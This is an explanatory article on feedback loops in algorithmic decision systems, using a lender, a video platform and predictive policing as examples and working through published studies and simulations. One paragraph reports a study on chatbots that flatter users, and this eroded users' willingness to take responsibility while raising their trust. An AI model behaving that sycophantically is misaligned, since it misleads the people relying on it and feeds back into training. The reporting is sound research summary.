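Individual loops differ from outcome loops in that their effects last beyond the case being decided. Suppose a borrower defaults because of a high interest rate. If she would repay her next loan at an ordinary rate as reliably as before, the high rate affected only the outcome. If the default used up her savings, it also changed her ability to repay. The lender could check whether such borrowers later fall behind on rent more often than similar borrowers who paid the ordinary rate. Similarly, a video platform could stop promoting a video to see whether users had come to like it or had clicked only because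 it was promoted.

Sampling and retraining loops both leave gaps in the training data. A sampling loop leaves out people who never apply, while a retraining loop leaves out people who apply but whose cases go unrecorded. The lender can tell the two apart by comparing its application log with its loan files. If the log lists 50 farmers and the loan files contain five, most of the gap arose after the farmers applied, through refusals or unaccepted offers. If the log also lists only five, few farmers are applying.

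The log doesn't record why people stay away, so the lender needs to ask them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys consumers and counts as "discouraged borrowers" those who needed credit but did not apply because they expected a refusal. They made up 8.5% of respondents in February 2025, the highest share since the survey began in 2013 (Fortune, 2025), and 8% that October, according to EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward*. These figures cover the whole market, so they show that the problem is common but not that any particular lender caused it. A lender could ask people in its own area the same question.

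### The lender's inventory

Suppose the lender charges a higher rate when the estimated probability of repayment is below 0.95, and reports all repayments and defaults to a credit bureau. Its completed inventory might look like this.

| Part | Causal question | Evidence needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies (s) | Would different people have applied if the lender had made other decisions? | Survey of non-applicants; how new applicants heard of the lender | Sampling loop. Borrowers tell friends within weeks, and people who expect a refusal stay away for years. |
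| Real traits (θ) | Would this person be more or less able to repay future loans? | Income and rent records for borrowers and similar refused applicants | Individual loop, mainly among people who defaulted. It can last for years. |
| Measured features (x) | Would her score or recorded debts be different? | Credit reports before and after the decision, compared with income records | Feature loop for borrowers who apply again, starting within months. |
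| Prediction (ŷ) | Would the same model give a different estimate for the same features? | Old applications run through the model again | No separate loop. The estimate changes only when the features or the model do. |
| Decision rule (h) | Would the cut-off or the pricing rule be different? | Dated record of changes and the reasons for them | No loop so far. Neither has changed. |
| Outcome (y) | Would she have repaid at a different rate? | Repayment by similar borrowers at different rates | Outcome loop for borrowers at the higher rate. Reuse takes one to two years. |
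| Stored records (X, Y) | Would her record be in the loan files? | Application log compared with loan files | Retraining loop. Refused applicants are missing from every later model. |

Pagan and colleagues point out that the set of loops that coexist depends on the causal effects of decisions in each setting. Two lenders could therefore use the same software and have different loops.

One loan can set off all five loops. Suppose a delivery driver borrows at the higher rate and defaults because of it, which changes the outcome. He loses his savings, which changes his real ability to repay, and his credit score falls. The lender adds his record to the training data. His brother, who had planned to apply, hears about the loan and decides not to.

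Loops can also hide each other. Suppose that 150 of the lender's 1,000 applicants score below 600. Word of mouth then replaces 50 higher-scoring applicants with 50 more who score below 600, while 50 others rise above 600 by repaying earlier loans. The share below 600 stays at 15%, well within the range that the lender's guarantee assumes, even though the applicants and the meaning of their scores may have changed.

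A system can be steady and still contain feedback. In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, a model with a fixed cut-off pushed the incoming data towards a stable state, after which there was no further drift to detect. The model's decisions were still shaping the data, and a different model could have made the data drift again. An analyst should therefore check each part of the pipeline even when the overall figures look stable.

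### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to count changes from outside the system as feedback. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) found in June 2026 that the share of consumers applying for credit was at its highest since October 2021, and that the rejection rate had fallen to 16.1% from 23.1% a year earlier. A lender that had recently relaxed its approval rule might attribute a rise in applications to its new reputation for leniency, when applications were also rising at other lenders. It should first compare its figures with the market's, then check whether a loop explains any remaining difference.

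Software faults can look like feedback too. If the job that updates credit scores fails, the lender may think its applicants have changed when it is only seeing old scores. Leest and colleagues suggest tracing a shift to the part of the system where it began, looking for a fault there, and turning to the environment only after ruling out internal causes. They accept that the cause may remain unclear. The approach is sensible, but it is so far a proposal, and they leave experiments and case studies to future work.

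Ordinary drift detectors don't distinguish feedback from other causes of drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test that does, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It divides cases into bands according to a feature, assigns each band a prediction regardless of what the model would predict, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If there is feedback, the number of cases in a band should change in response to the swaps. The test detected simulated feedback in a loan dataset almost every time, except at the weakest setting. Across the experiments, it also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. To use the test, a lender would have to approve or refuse some applicants based on their assigned predictions instead of their merits, which would be expensive and hard to justify to the people it refused.

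Another mistake is to assume that every retrained model has a feedback loop. Refitting a model on purchased repayment records, for instance, creates one only if the lender's own decisions affect those records.

Analysts can also miss loops that run through an organisation's own staff. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications. They found that loan officers whose pay depended on lending volume manipulated ratings, even though the bank computed the ratings only from supposedly verifiable information. In an earlier version of the study, they describe officers entering an application several times to get it over the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

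This is a feature loop, since an unfavourable result led the officer to change the inputs. A lender that stores only the final version of each application can't detect the loop, so it should keep every attempt and record who made each change. Staff can also pass on a model's influence without meaning to cheat. If loan officers see the model's estimate before writing their own assessments, and the lender uses those assessments to train its next model, the new model will learn partly from the old one's estimates.

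Finally, a loop can pass through another company's data. The lender buys credit scores from a bureau, which computes them partly from repayments and defaults that the lender has reported, so the scores are not fully independent evidence about applicants. For each outside source, the lender should find out whether its own reports are among the inputs and how long they take to affect the data it receives.

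## Sampling and retraining loops: whose records reach the data

A sampling loop and a retraining loop can both keep farmers out of the lender's loan files. In either case, the lender fits its next model to few records of farmers, and that model may treat them badly enough to widen the gap.

### Users who leave when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that people can stop using, such as speech recognisers. The developer repeatedly fits a model that minimises the average loss over current users, where a user's loss measures how bad the predictions are for that person. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model can predict badly for its members and still have a low average loss. Some of them then leave, and the group counts for even less when the developer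 fits the next model.

The paper's retention model gives the expected number of users in group k, nₖ, from one round to the next:

nₖ(t+1) = nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of its members who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Fewer members stay as the loss rises. A group shrinks when the number who leave, nₖ(1 − ν(Rₖ)), is larger than bₖ.

Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 newcomers a round and loses a fraction of its members equal to its error rate. At an error rate of 20%, a group settles at 5,000 members, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each round. If a new model raises the first group's error rate to 50%, that group falls to 3,500, then 2,750, and eventually settles at 2,000. If the same model cuts the second group's error rate to 10%, that group grows to 10,000. The first group's share of all users falls from half to a sixth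 even before the developer retrains on the new mix.

Retraining can start this process even when the groups begin with the same size and loss. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a service has to give everyone the same number. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. The best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. With ν(R) = e⁻ᴿ, about 37% of users stay each round.

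Suppose that by chance one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other is 1% below. The best compromise moves to 0.01, so the larger group's loss falls to 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to 1.02. More of the larger group stay, and in the next round it is about 1.1% above its balanced size. At first, the imbalance grows by roughly a tenth per round, and the service ends up giving one group what it wants.

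For K groups of equal size and equal loss R, and a loss function that is suitably bowl-shaped, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

The left side, ρ, measures how much a small change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses after the developer refits the model. It is large when the groups need different things from one model. On the right side, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users that newcomers replace each round, which moves the groups back towards balance, and −ν′(R) is how sharply retention falls as the loss rises. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. A service is therefore most at risk when its groups need different things from the model, few newcomers join, and users readily leave when their loss rises.

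The process can be slow. In a simulated classification task, the two groups started at the same size, and one simple rule would have served both well. On most runs, accuracy for one group collapsed only after about 300 rounds of retraining. A platform that retrains every night would reach that point within a year, while a lender that refits its model once a year would take about 300 years.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

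Developers often don't know which users belong to which group, so they can't give the smaller group more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which replaces the average loss with the worst average loss over all reweighted versions of the data within a certain distance of the original. If the smallest group makes up a fraction α of users, a distance of (1/α − 1)² includes a version that consists only of that group. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as any group's loss, so keeping it low keeps every group's loss low.

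In practice, the developer picks a threshold, ignores every record whose loss is below it, and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, a record with a loss of 1 contributes 0.01 and a record with a loss of 2 contributes 1.21, or 121 times as much. The people the model serves worst therefore have the most influence on the fit, regardless of which group they belong to.

In the simulated task, this method kept accuracy at about 80% where accuracy under ordinary training had collapsed. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on people. They trained text-autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions, and paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets, each using one of the systems. When they used the workers' answers to simulate repeated retraining, the new method raised the minority group's median satisfaction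 from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority. "Retention" here means that workers said they would keep using the system, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

The method wouldn't suit our lender. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call it unsuitable for loans, because the groups it ends up protecting may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. It also gives the most weight to records that look like outliers, which may come from fraudsters rather than farmers. Reweighting also can't help people who have no records.

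In the retention model, people leave because the predictions about them are wrong. But a refused loan applicant may stay away whether or not the refusal was justified, so a lender's retention of a group depends on how often it refuses that group's applicants. A group that repays less often would shrink even under a perfectly accurate model.

### A platform that loses most of one group

Pagan and colleagues simulate a sampling loop in which people leave after an unfavourable decision. A platform has 1,000 users, 496 from group 1 and 504 from group 2, and recommends one video to anyone whose predicted interest is above 0.5. Actual interest runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. Users who don't get the recommendation leave, and a newcomer replaces each of them. The probability that the newcomer belongs to group 1 equals group 1's current share of users, on the assumption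 that people attract others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, group 2 has fallen from 504 users to 89, where it stays.

The replacement rule creates the loop, because whenever someone from group 1 replaces someone from group 2, the next newcomer is slightly more likely to come from group 1. But much of the fall would probably happen without the loop. Interest has a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups, so if it follows a bell curve, about 91% of group 2 are below the cut-off, compared with 9% of group 1. Even if newcomers came equally from both groups, roughly nine in ten of those who stayed would belong to group 1.

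The rule matters more for whether group 2 can recover. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a steady inflow from every group, so a group that has shrunk can grow back once the model improves. Under Pagan and colleagues' rule, a small group attracts few newcomers, and a group that has disappeared can't return. A lender that advertises steadily across its whole state is closer to Hashimoto and colleagues' assumption, while one that relies on word of mouth is closer to Pagan and colleagues' rule.

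The decline stops at 89 because everyone left is interested enough to get the recommendation. Those 89 people are unusual members of their group, so their records provide little information about the members who left. The same is true of group 1, though to a lesser extent. The lender therefore needs to know both how many farmers are in its loan files and whether they resemble the farmers who stopped applying.

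### Selective labels

A dataset has selective labels when it contains outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision, as the lender's loan files do. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of models that predict reoffending, whose developers know the outcomes only for released prisoners.

With selective labels, a model's optimistic mistakes tend to get corrected, while its pessimistic ones can last indefinitely. Suppose the lender's model estimates that farmers repay 95% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. The lender approves 100 farmers, sees about 15 defaults, and corrects the estimate when it next refits the model. Now suppose the model estimates 85% and the true figure is 95%. The estimate is below the 90% cut-off, so the lender refuses every farmer and never gets a record that could show the mistake.

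Even with plenty of records on a group, a lender can misjudge its risk if staff approve loans using information that the files don't contain. Say 100 people with a score of 600 apply, and loan officers approve the 40 who seem most dependable in an interview. Of those, 36 repay, or 90%. If only 70% of the other 60 would have repaid, the rate for all 100 would have been 78%. A model that uses only scores will learn the 90% rate, and collecting more records in the same way won't correct it. If the lender then uses the model to approve everyone with a score of 600, it will get more than twice as many defaults as it expects.

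Pagan and colleagues also simulate a retraining loop on their platform. They start with a model fitted to such noisy data that it predicts an interest of 0.5 for everyone. The platform shows the video to some users and stores only their reactions. It soon learns to recommend the video to people who clicked on most earlier recommendations, and most of these people are in group 1. The average prediction error for group 1 quickly approaches zero. For group 2, it stays large for much longer before also approaching zero.

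The bias shrinks for both groups, but more slowly for one. The recovery depends on the few members of group 2 who clicked often enough to get the recommendation, because they supply the missing records. If no farmer ever reaches the lender's cut-off, there will be no similar recovery. The simulation also uses the same relationship between past clicks and interest for both groups, so what the platform learns about group 1 partly carries over to group 2. A lender can't count on this, because a low bank balance in March may be a bad sign for someone with a monthly salary and mean nothing for a farmer who gets paid after the harvest.

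### Patrols as draws from an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Ensign and colleagues divide these records into reported incidents, which come from residents, and discovered incidents, which come from the patrols. Discovered incidents create a retraining loop, because officers can only discover crime where the software has sent them.

Ensign and colleagues analyse this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas. The urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in the first area and a black ball for every one in the second. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The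 model assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at the true rate, an assumption that favours the software.

#### Equal crime rates

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, so each should get half the patrols. An area with more balls in the urn gets more visits, and more visits bring more balls. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the split eventually settles, but it can settle almost anywhere. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters are the starting counts of balls, and the true crime rate has no effect on it.

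If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 100 of each, the first area's share will probably end up between 43% and 57%. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, because police used to patrol the first area more, that area will get 60% of patrols on average, however long the process runs. A long history makes the result more predictable, but it also preserves any imbalance in that history.

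#### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose that a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second. The first area's fair share of patrols is 10/21, or 47.6%. Let x be its actual share. On an average day, the officer adds 0.10x records for the first area and 0.11(1 − x) for the second, so the first area's share of new records is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

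This is smaller than x whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1. At x = 50%, for example, it is 47.6%, and at x = 47.6% it is 45.2%. The share keeps falling rather than settling at the fair share. Ensign and colleagues prove that it falls to zero in the long run, so all patrols eventually go to the second area, whatever the starting counts.

The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. On average, the first area's count grows as the 10/11th power of the second's, which is almost as fast. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, the first area will still get about 45% of patrols after 40 years. The split changes much faster if the crime rates are further apart, patrols find more crime per day, or old records expire, since each new record then makes up more of the total.

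The urn model goes wrong because it counts recorded crimes without dividing by the number of police visits. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more of the records from the area that police visit more. The lender normally avoids this mistake because it estimates repayments per loan, not total repayments. It would make the mistake if it advertised wherever it had the most good loans on file, because the places where it had lent most would look the most promising.

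#### Adding residents' reports

Real departments also receive reports from residents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w be the weight of reports in the data and 1 − w the weight of discoveries, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two crime rates. If residents report crime at the true rates, the average day adds c₁[(1 − w)x + w] to the first area's count and c₂[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w] to the second's. The split stops moving when the first area's share of these additions equals x. Solving for x gives

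x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − qκ ),

where q is the first area's fair share and κ = w(c₁ + c₂) / ((1 − w)(c₂ − c₁)). The number κ compares the weight of reports with the difference in discoveries that drives the loop.

With a 10% weight on reports, κ is 0.021/0.009, or about 2.33. The formula then gives 1.667 − √(2.778 − 1.111), which is about 0.376. The table shows the result for other weights.

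| Weight on residents' reports | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (the fair share) |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the worst outcome, and a 50% weight leaves an error of only about one percentage point. The error grows with the difference in crime rates. If the rates were 10% and 20%, the first area's fair share would be 33.3%, but it would get 26.8% with a 50% weight on reports. Ensign and colleagues point out that a department also has the most to gain from moving its patrols when crime rates differ greatly.

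These figures assume that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes and that patrols don't affect that fraction. If people in the first area distrust the police and report half as many crimes, that area will get too few patrols even at a weight of 100%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls, and the area with the second most started with 379. Old balls disappeared at a rate of 1% a day. The first area's fair share of patrols was 56.7%, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. Weighting discoveries and reports equally brought the result closer to the fair share, but it was still wrong.

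### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland estimates come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software. Each recorded crime raises the algorithm's predicted crime rate at that location, and the increase then fades, somewhat as aftershocks do after an earthquake. Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm Oakland's police records of drug crime and computed which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. To estimate where drug use actually occurred, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

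Police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city as in the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though their estimated rates of drug use were similar. This result shows only that a model fitted to skewed records reproduces the skew. It doesn't involve a loop, because Lum and Isaac assumed at this stage that extra patrols would find no extra crime.

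They then added a loop by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. But the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols found that much more crime. The deployment was also hypothetical. Oakland's police had turned the software down, according to the headline of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

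Critics could also object that the drug-use estimates are based on where people live, not where they buy or use drugs. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, by the human rights data non-profit HRDAG, answers that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop doesn't depend on these estimates, because extra discoveries would skew even a representative set of records. That is right, but the estimate of how unfairly the algorithm would have treated Black residents does depend on the drug-use estimates.

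*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Each day's map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. Lum and Isaac later tested the same algorithm, which two of the 2018 paper's three authors had helped develop.

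The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and neither did the total number of arrests in any division. Inside the boxes, police made many more arrests on algorithm days, for instance 208 compared with 102 in the Southwest division. But the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third.

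The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not greatly change who got arrested. It is weaker evidence about arrests inside the boxes, because there were few of them. In the Foothill division, police arrested two Black people in the analysts' boxes and nine in the algorithm's. The trial also didn't cover stops and searches, and it couldn't show whether arrests were biased both on days when police used the analysts' map and on days when they used the algorithm's.

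The comparison provides almost no evidence about feedback. The two kinds of day alternated at random within each division, so a crime that police recorded on an algorithm day could influence later maps of both kinds. If the records had become increasingly skewed, both conditions would have been affected, and comparing them would not have revealed the skew.

The algorithm also used different data in the two cities. In Los Angeles it used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims usually report. In Lum and Isaac's simulation it used drug crimes, which mostly come to light through police activity. In terms of the urn, Los Angeles was near the bottom of the table and the simulation was near the top, so the two results are compatible. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or discretionary offences.

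### Newer evidence

Independent evidence from working systems is still scarce. An article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, blames the vendors for not releasing their raw data. *The Markup*, a news outlet, did examine real PredPol predictions and, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), found that they were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. This finding shows where the software sent police, but not how much of the difference came from a loop, skewed historical records, or real differences in crime.

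Most recent research still relies on simulation. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for analysing long-term fairness, includes a policing case with synthetic crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. One version of the older method used the past month's records and another used a longer history.

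They simulated 300 days in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so one officer would detect half of the crimes, two 75%, and three 87.5%. Each additional officer adds fewer detections than the last, which should make the loop weaker than in the urn model.

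PredPol's algorithm had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and was usually the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of the older method and three for the longer version. A department that judged the algorithm by its first-year average might therefore choose it and then see its advantage shrink.

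The direction of the bias depended on the data. Patrols tended to drift towards Black neighbourhoods when the algorithm used only records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes. A loop of this kind amplifies whatever pattern the records contain, so nobody can tell which group it will hurt without looking at the records. However, Semsar and colleagues treat the city's records as a complete list of its crimes. If police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods for years, those crimes would be missing from the simulation, so it can measure the bias that the loop adds but can't detect bias already in the records.

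None of these simulations allows for the possibility that patrols prevent crime. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) measured this effect in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that determined the daily boxes, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could see where police would have gone without the change. She compared crime in boxes police received before the change with crime in similar boxes they no longer received afterward.

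Sending police to the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. It also appeared to increase recorded traffic offences, which officers have more discretion to pursue. It reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, but appeared to increase arrests of Black people in traffic incidents.

The direction of the loop therefore depends on which crimes a department uses as data. With traffic offences, more patrols produce more records, which lead to more patrols, as in the urn. With burglaries, patrols may prevent some of the crimes that would have been recorded, and fewer records lead to fewer patrols. These records can also mislead the department, because a quiet month in a heavily patrolled area may mean either that the area has become safe or that the patrols are working and crime will return when they leave.

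## Individual and feature loops: changed people and changed measurements

Patrols that prevent burglaries change what people do as well as what police record. Pagan and colleagues discuss a more general case, in which a decision-maker has too few inspectors to cover all its sites. Incidents become more common at sites that nobody inspects and rarer at sites that inspectors visit often. Pagan and colleagues class this as an individual loop because the decisions change the real rate of incidents.

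A loan default can wipe out a borrower's savings and lower her credit score, but only the change in her score is a change in measurement. If her score falls further than her ability to repay, a lender can correct for that by measuring her ability better, though this won't restore her savings.

### How repeated recommendations move an opinion

Pagan and colleagues simulate an individual loop on the video platform from their sampling simulation, again with a cut-off of 0.5. This time nobody leaves. Instead, a recommendation raises the user's interest θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the lack of one lowers it. The new interest is a weighted average of the old interest and the platform's decision:

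θₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)θₜ + w·dₜ

Here dₜ is 1 if the platform recommends the video and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of the latest decision.

Suppose w is 0.1 and the platform predicts interest perfectly. Ana starts at 0.55 and gets the recommendation, so her interest rises to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.595. Ben starts at 0.45 and doesn't get it, so his falls to 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The decisions stay the same in every later round, because each user has moved further from the cut-off.

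| Round | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.365 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 0.69 |

Ana moves toward 1 and Ben toward 0, and the weight affects only how fast they move. In a later simulation of opinions, *Mitigating Biases in Decision-Making Systems* (De Pasquale, 2024) used weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5, a user covers half the remaining distance in one round, while at 0.01 this takes about 69 rounds.

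The rule also widens the difference between groups. As in the sampling simulation, the groups' average interests start at 0.7 and 0.3. If interest follows a bell curve, about 91% of group 1 and 9% of group 2 are above the cut-off. With perfect predictions, the averages would move towards 0.91 and 0.09, roughly doubling the difference. The individual loop therefore increases historical bias. A platform that then measured everyone's interest accurately would find a large difference between the groups, but could not tell from the measurements that its own recommendations had caused about half of it.

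The extreme result depends on the assumption that nothing pulls people back. De Pasquale, one of Pagan's co-authors, drops this assumption in the later model, where users also respond to their friends and are continually drawn towards their original opinion. A user without friends then settles on an opinion between the original and the recommended one. If the two pulls are equally strong, Ana ends up at 0.775 instead of 1.

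Princeton CITP's *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* points out that simulation results describe a model, not a real platform. Simulations can show what follows if recommendations change people, but finding out whether recommendations do this takes experiments.

### Experiments on human judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of 300 new arrays as more sad.

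The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a model can't predict the right answer from its input, it makes the fewest errors by giving the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on other labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When the labels were random and 53% were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time.

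Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They first completed 150 trials alone and, apart from a small bias at the start, favoured neither answer. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they couldn't have been copying it.

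Three more groups of 50 did the same task, but the answers came from a different source or the source was described differently. The table shows how much more often each group answered "more sad" than it had when working alone.

| Where the answers came from | What participants were told | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 |
| Network | another person | 3.9 |
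| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | another person | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network's answers had more influence partly because they were more biased, but what participants were told about the source also mattered. When participants disagreed with answers that came from other people, they changed their own 11% of the time if they knew the source and 32% of the time if they thought the source was an AI.

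In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked alone and then with three simple algorithms, one of which overstated the percentage by an average of 25 points. With that algorithm, participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high, a shift of about a twelfth of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for longer, and their average bias reached 5 points. The accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The third, which made large random errors, had no significant effect. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

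The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for pictures of financial managers. The researchers showed 100 participants six faces at a time and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw the generated pictures picked the white man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

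Only the experiment with faces comes close to a complete feedback loop. People's judgements changed the network, and the network changed people's judgements, but these were different people, and the researchers didn't train another network on the changed judgements. In the other two experiments, participants couldn't affect the algorithm or the image generator, so the results show only an effect on people.

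None of the experiments shows how long the effect lasts, a question Glickman and Sharot leave to further research. Duration matters for an individual loop because a bias that disappears an hour after someone stops using the system can distort data collected during use but is hardly a change in the person.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* suggests breaking the loop between people and recommenders into stages that researchers can test separately. An individual loop requires that recommendations change what people watch or read, that this changes what they want or believe, and that the change affects what the system later learns about them. An experiment may provide evidence for one stage but not the others.

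*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* combines a mathematical analysis and simulations with a large experiment on Facebook users. In the simulations, users' preferences drifted apart and echo chambers formed. In the experiment, a countermeasure tailored to each user increased engagement. This evidence is valuable because it comes from a live system, but engagement measures what people do on the platform. Users may have responded to better recommendations without any change in what they like, so the experiment supports the first stage much more than the second.

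Conversations with chatbots can also change people. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering, overly agreeable answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. These answers also increased users' trust in the AI and their preference for it. The study shows only an effect on people, but a loop could form if a developer trained its next model on users' preferences, because that model would probably be even more agreeable.

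Most tests of recommenders can't detect an individual loop. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested recommenders on stored data without updating the model. The users in a stored dataset have already made their choices, so a new recommender can't change them. Even if a good experiment showed an effect on what individuals consume, Tech Policy Press warns that this wouldn't establish an effect on society.

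### When more loans lower a group's credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study what lending does to credit scores. In their numerical model, a score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is zero when p is 2/3. A loan to someone who repays 90% of the time raises her score by 52.5 points on average, while a loan to someone who repays half the time lowers it by 37.5. People who get no loan keep the same score on average.

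Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 20 would repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7, and 50 with probability 0.5. The lender knows these probabilities and lends to the most reliable people first.

| Loans granted | Expected change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 84 | 0 |
| 90 | −2.25 |
| 100 | −6 |

The first 50 loans go to people with a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, so they raise the group's average score. Each further loan lowers it, and after 84 loans the average is back where it started. Liu and colleagues call a graph of these changes the outcome curve. They call the part where the average falls below its starting point "active harm". "Relative harm" means the group does worse than it would have under a lender that simply maximised profit.

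A lender that maximises profit normally stops lending well before the point of active harm. It loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when she repays. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. As long as the break-even probability is above 2/3, every loan the lender wants to make has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score. Our lender's cut-off of 0.9 meets this condition.

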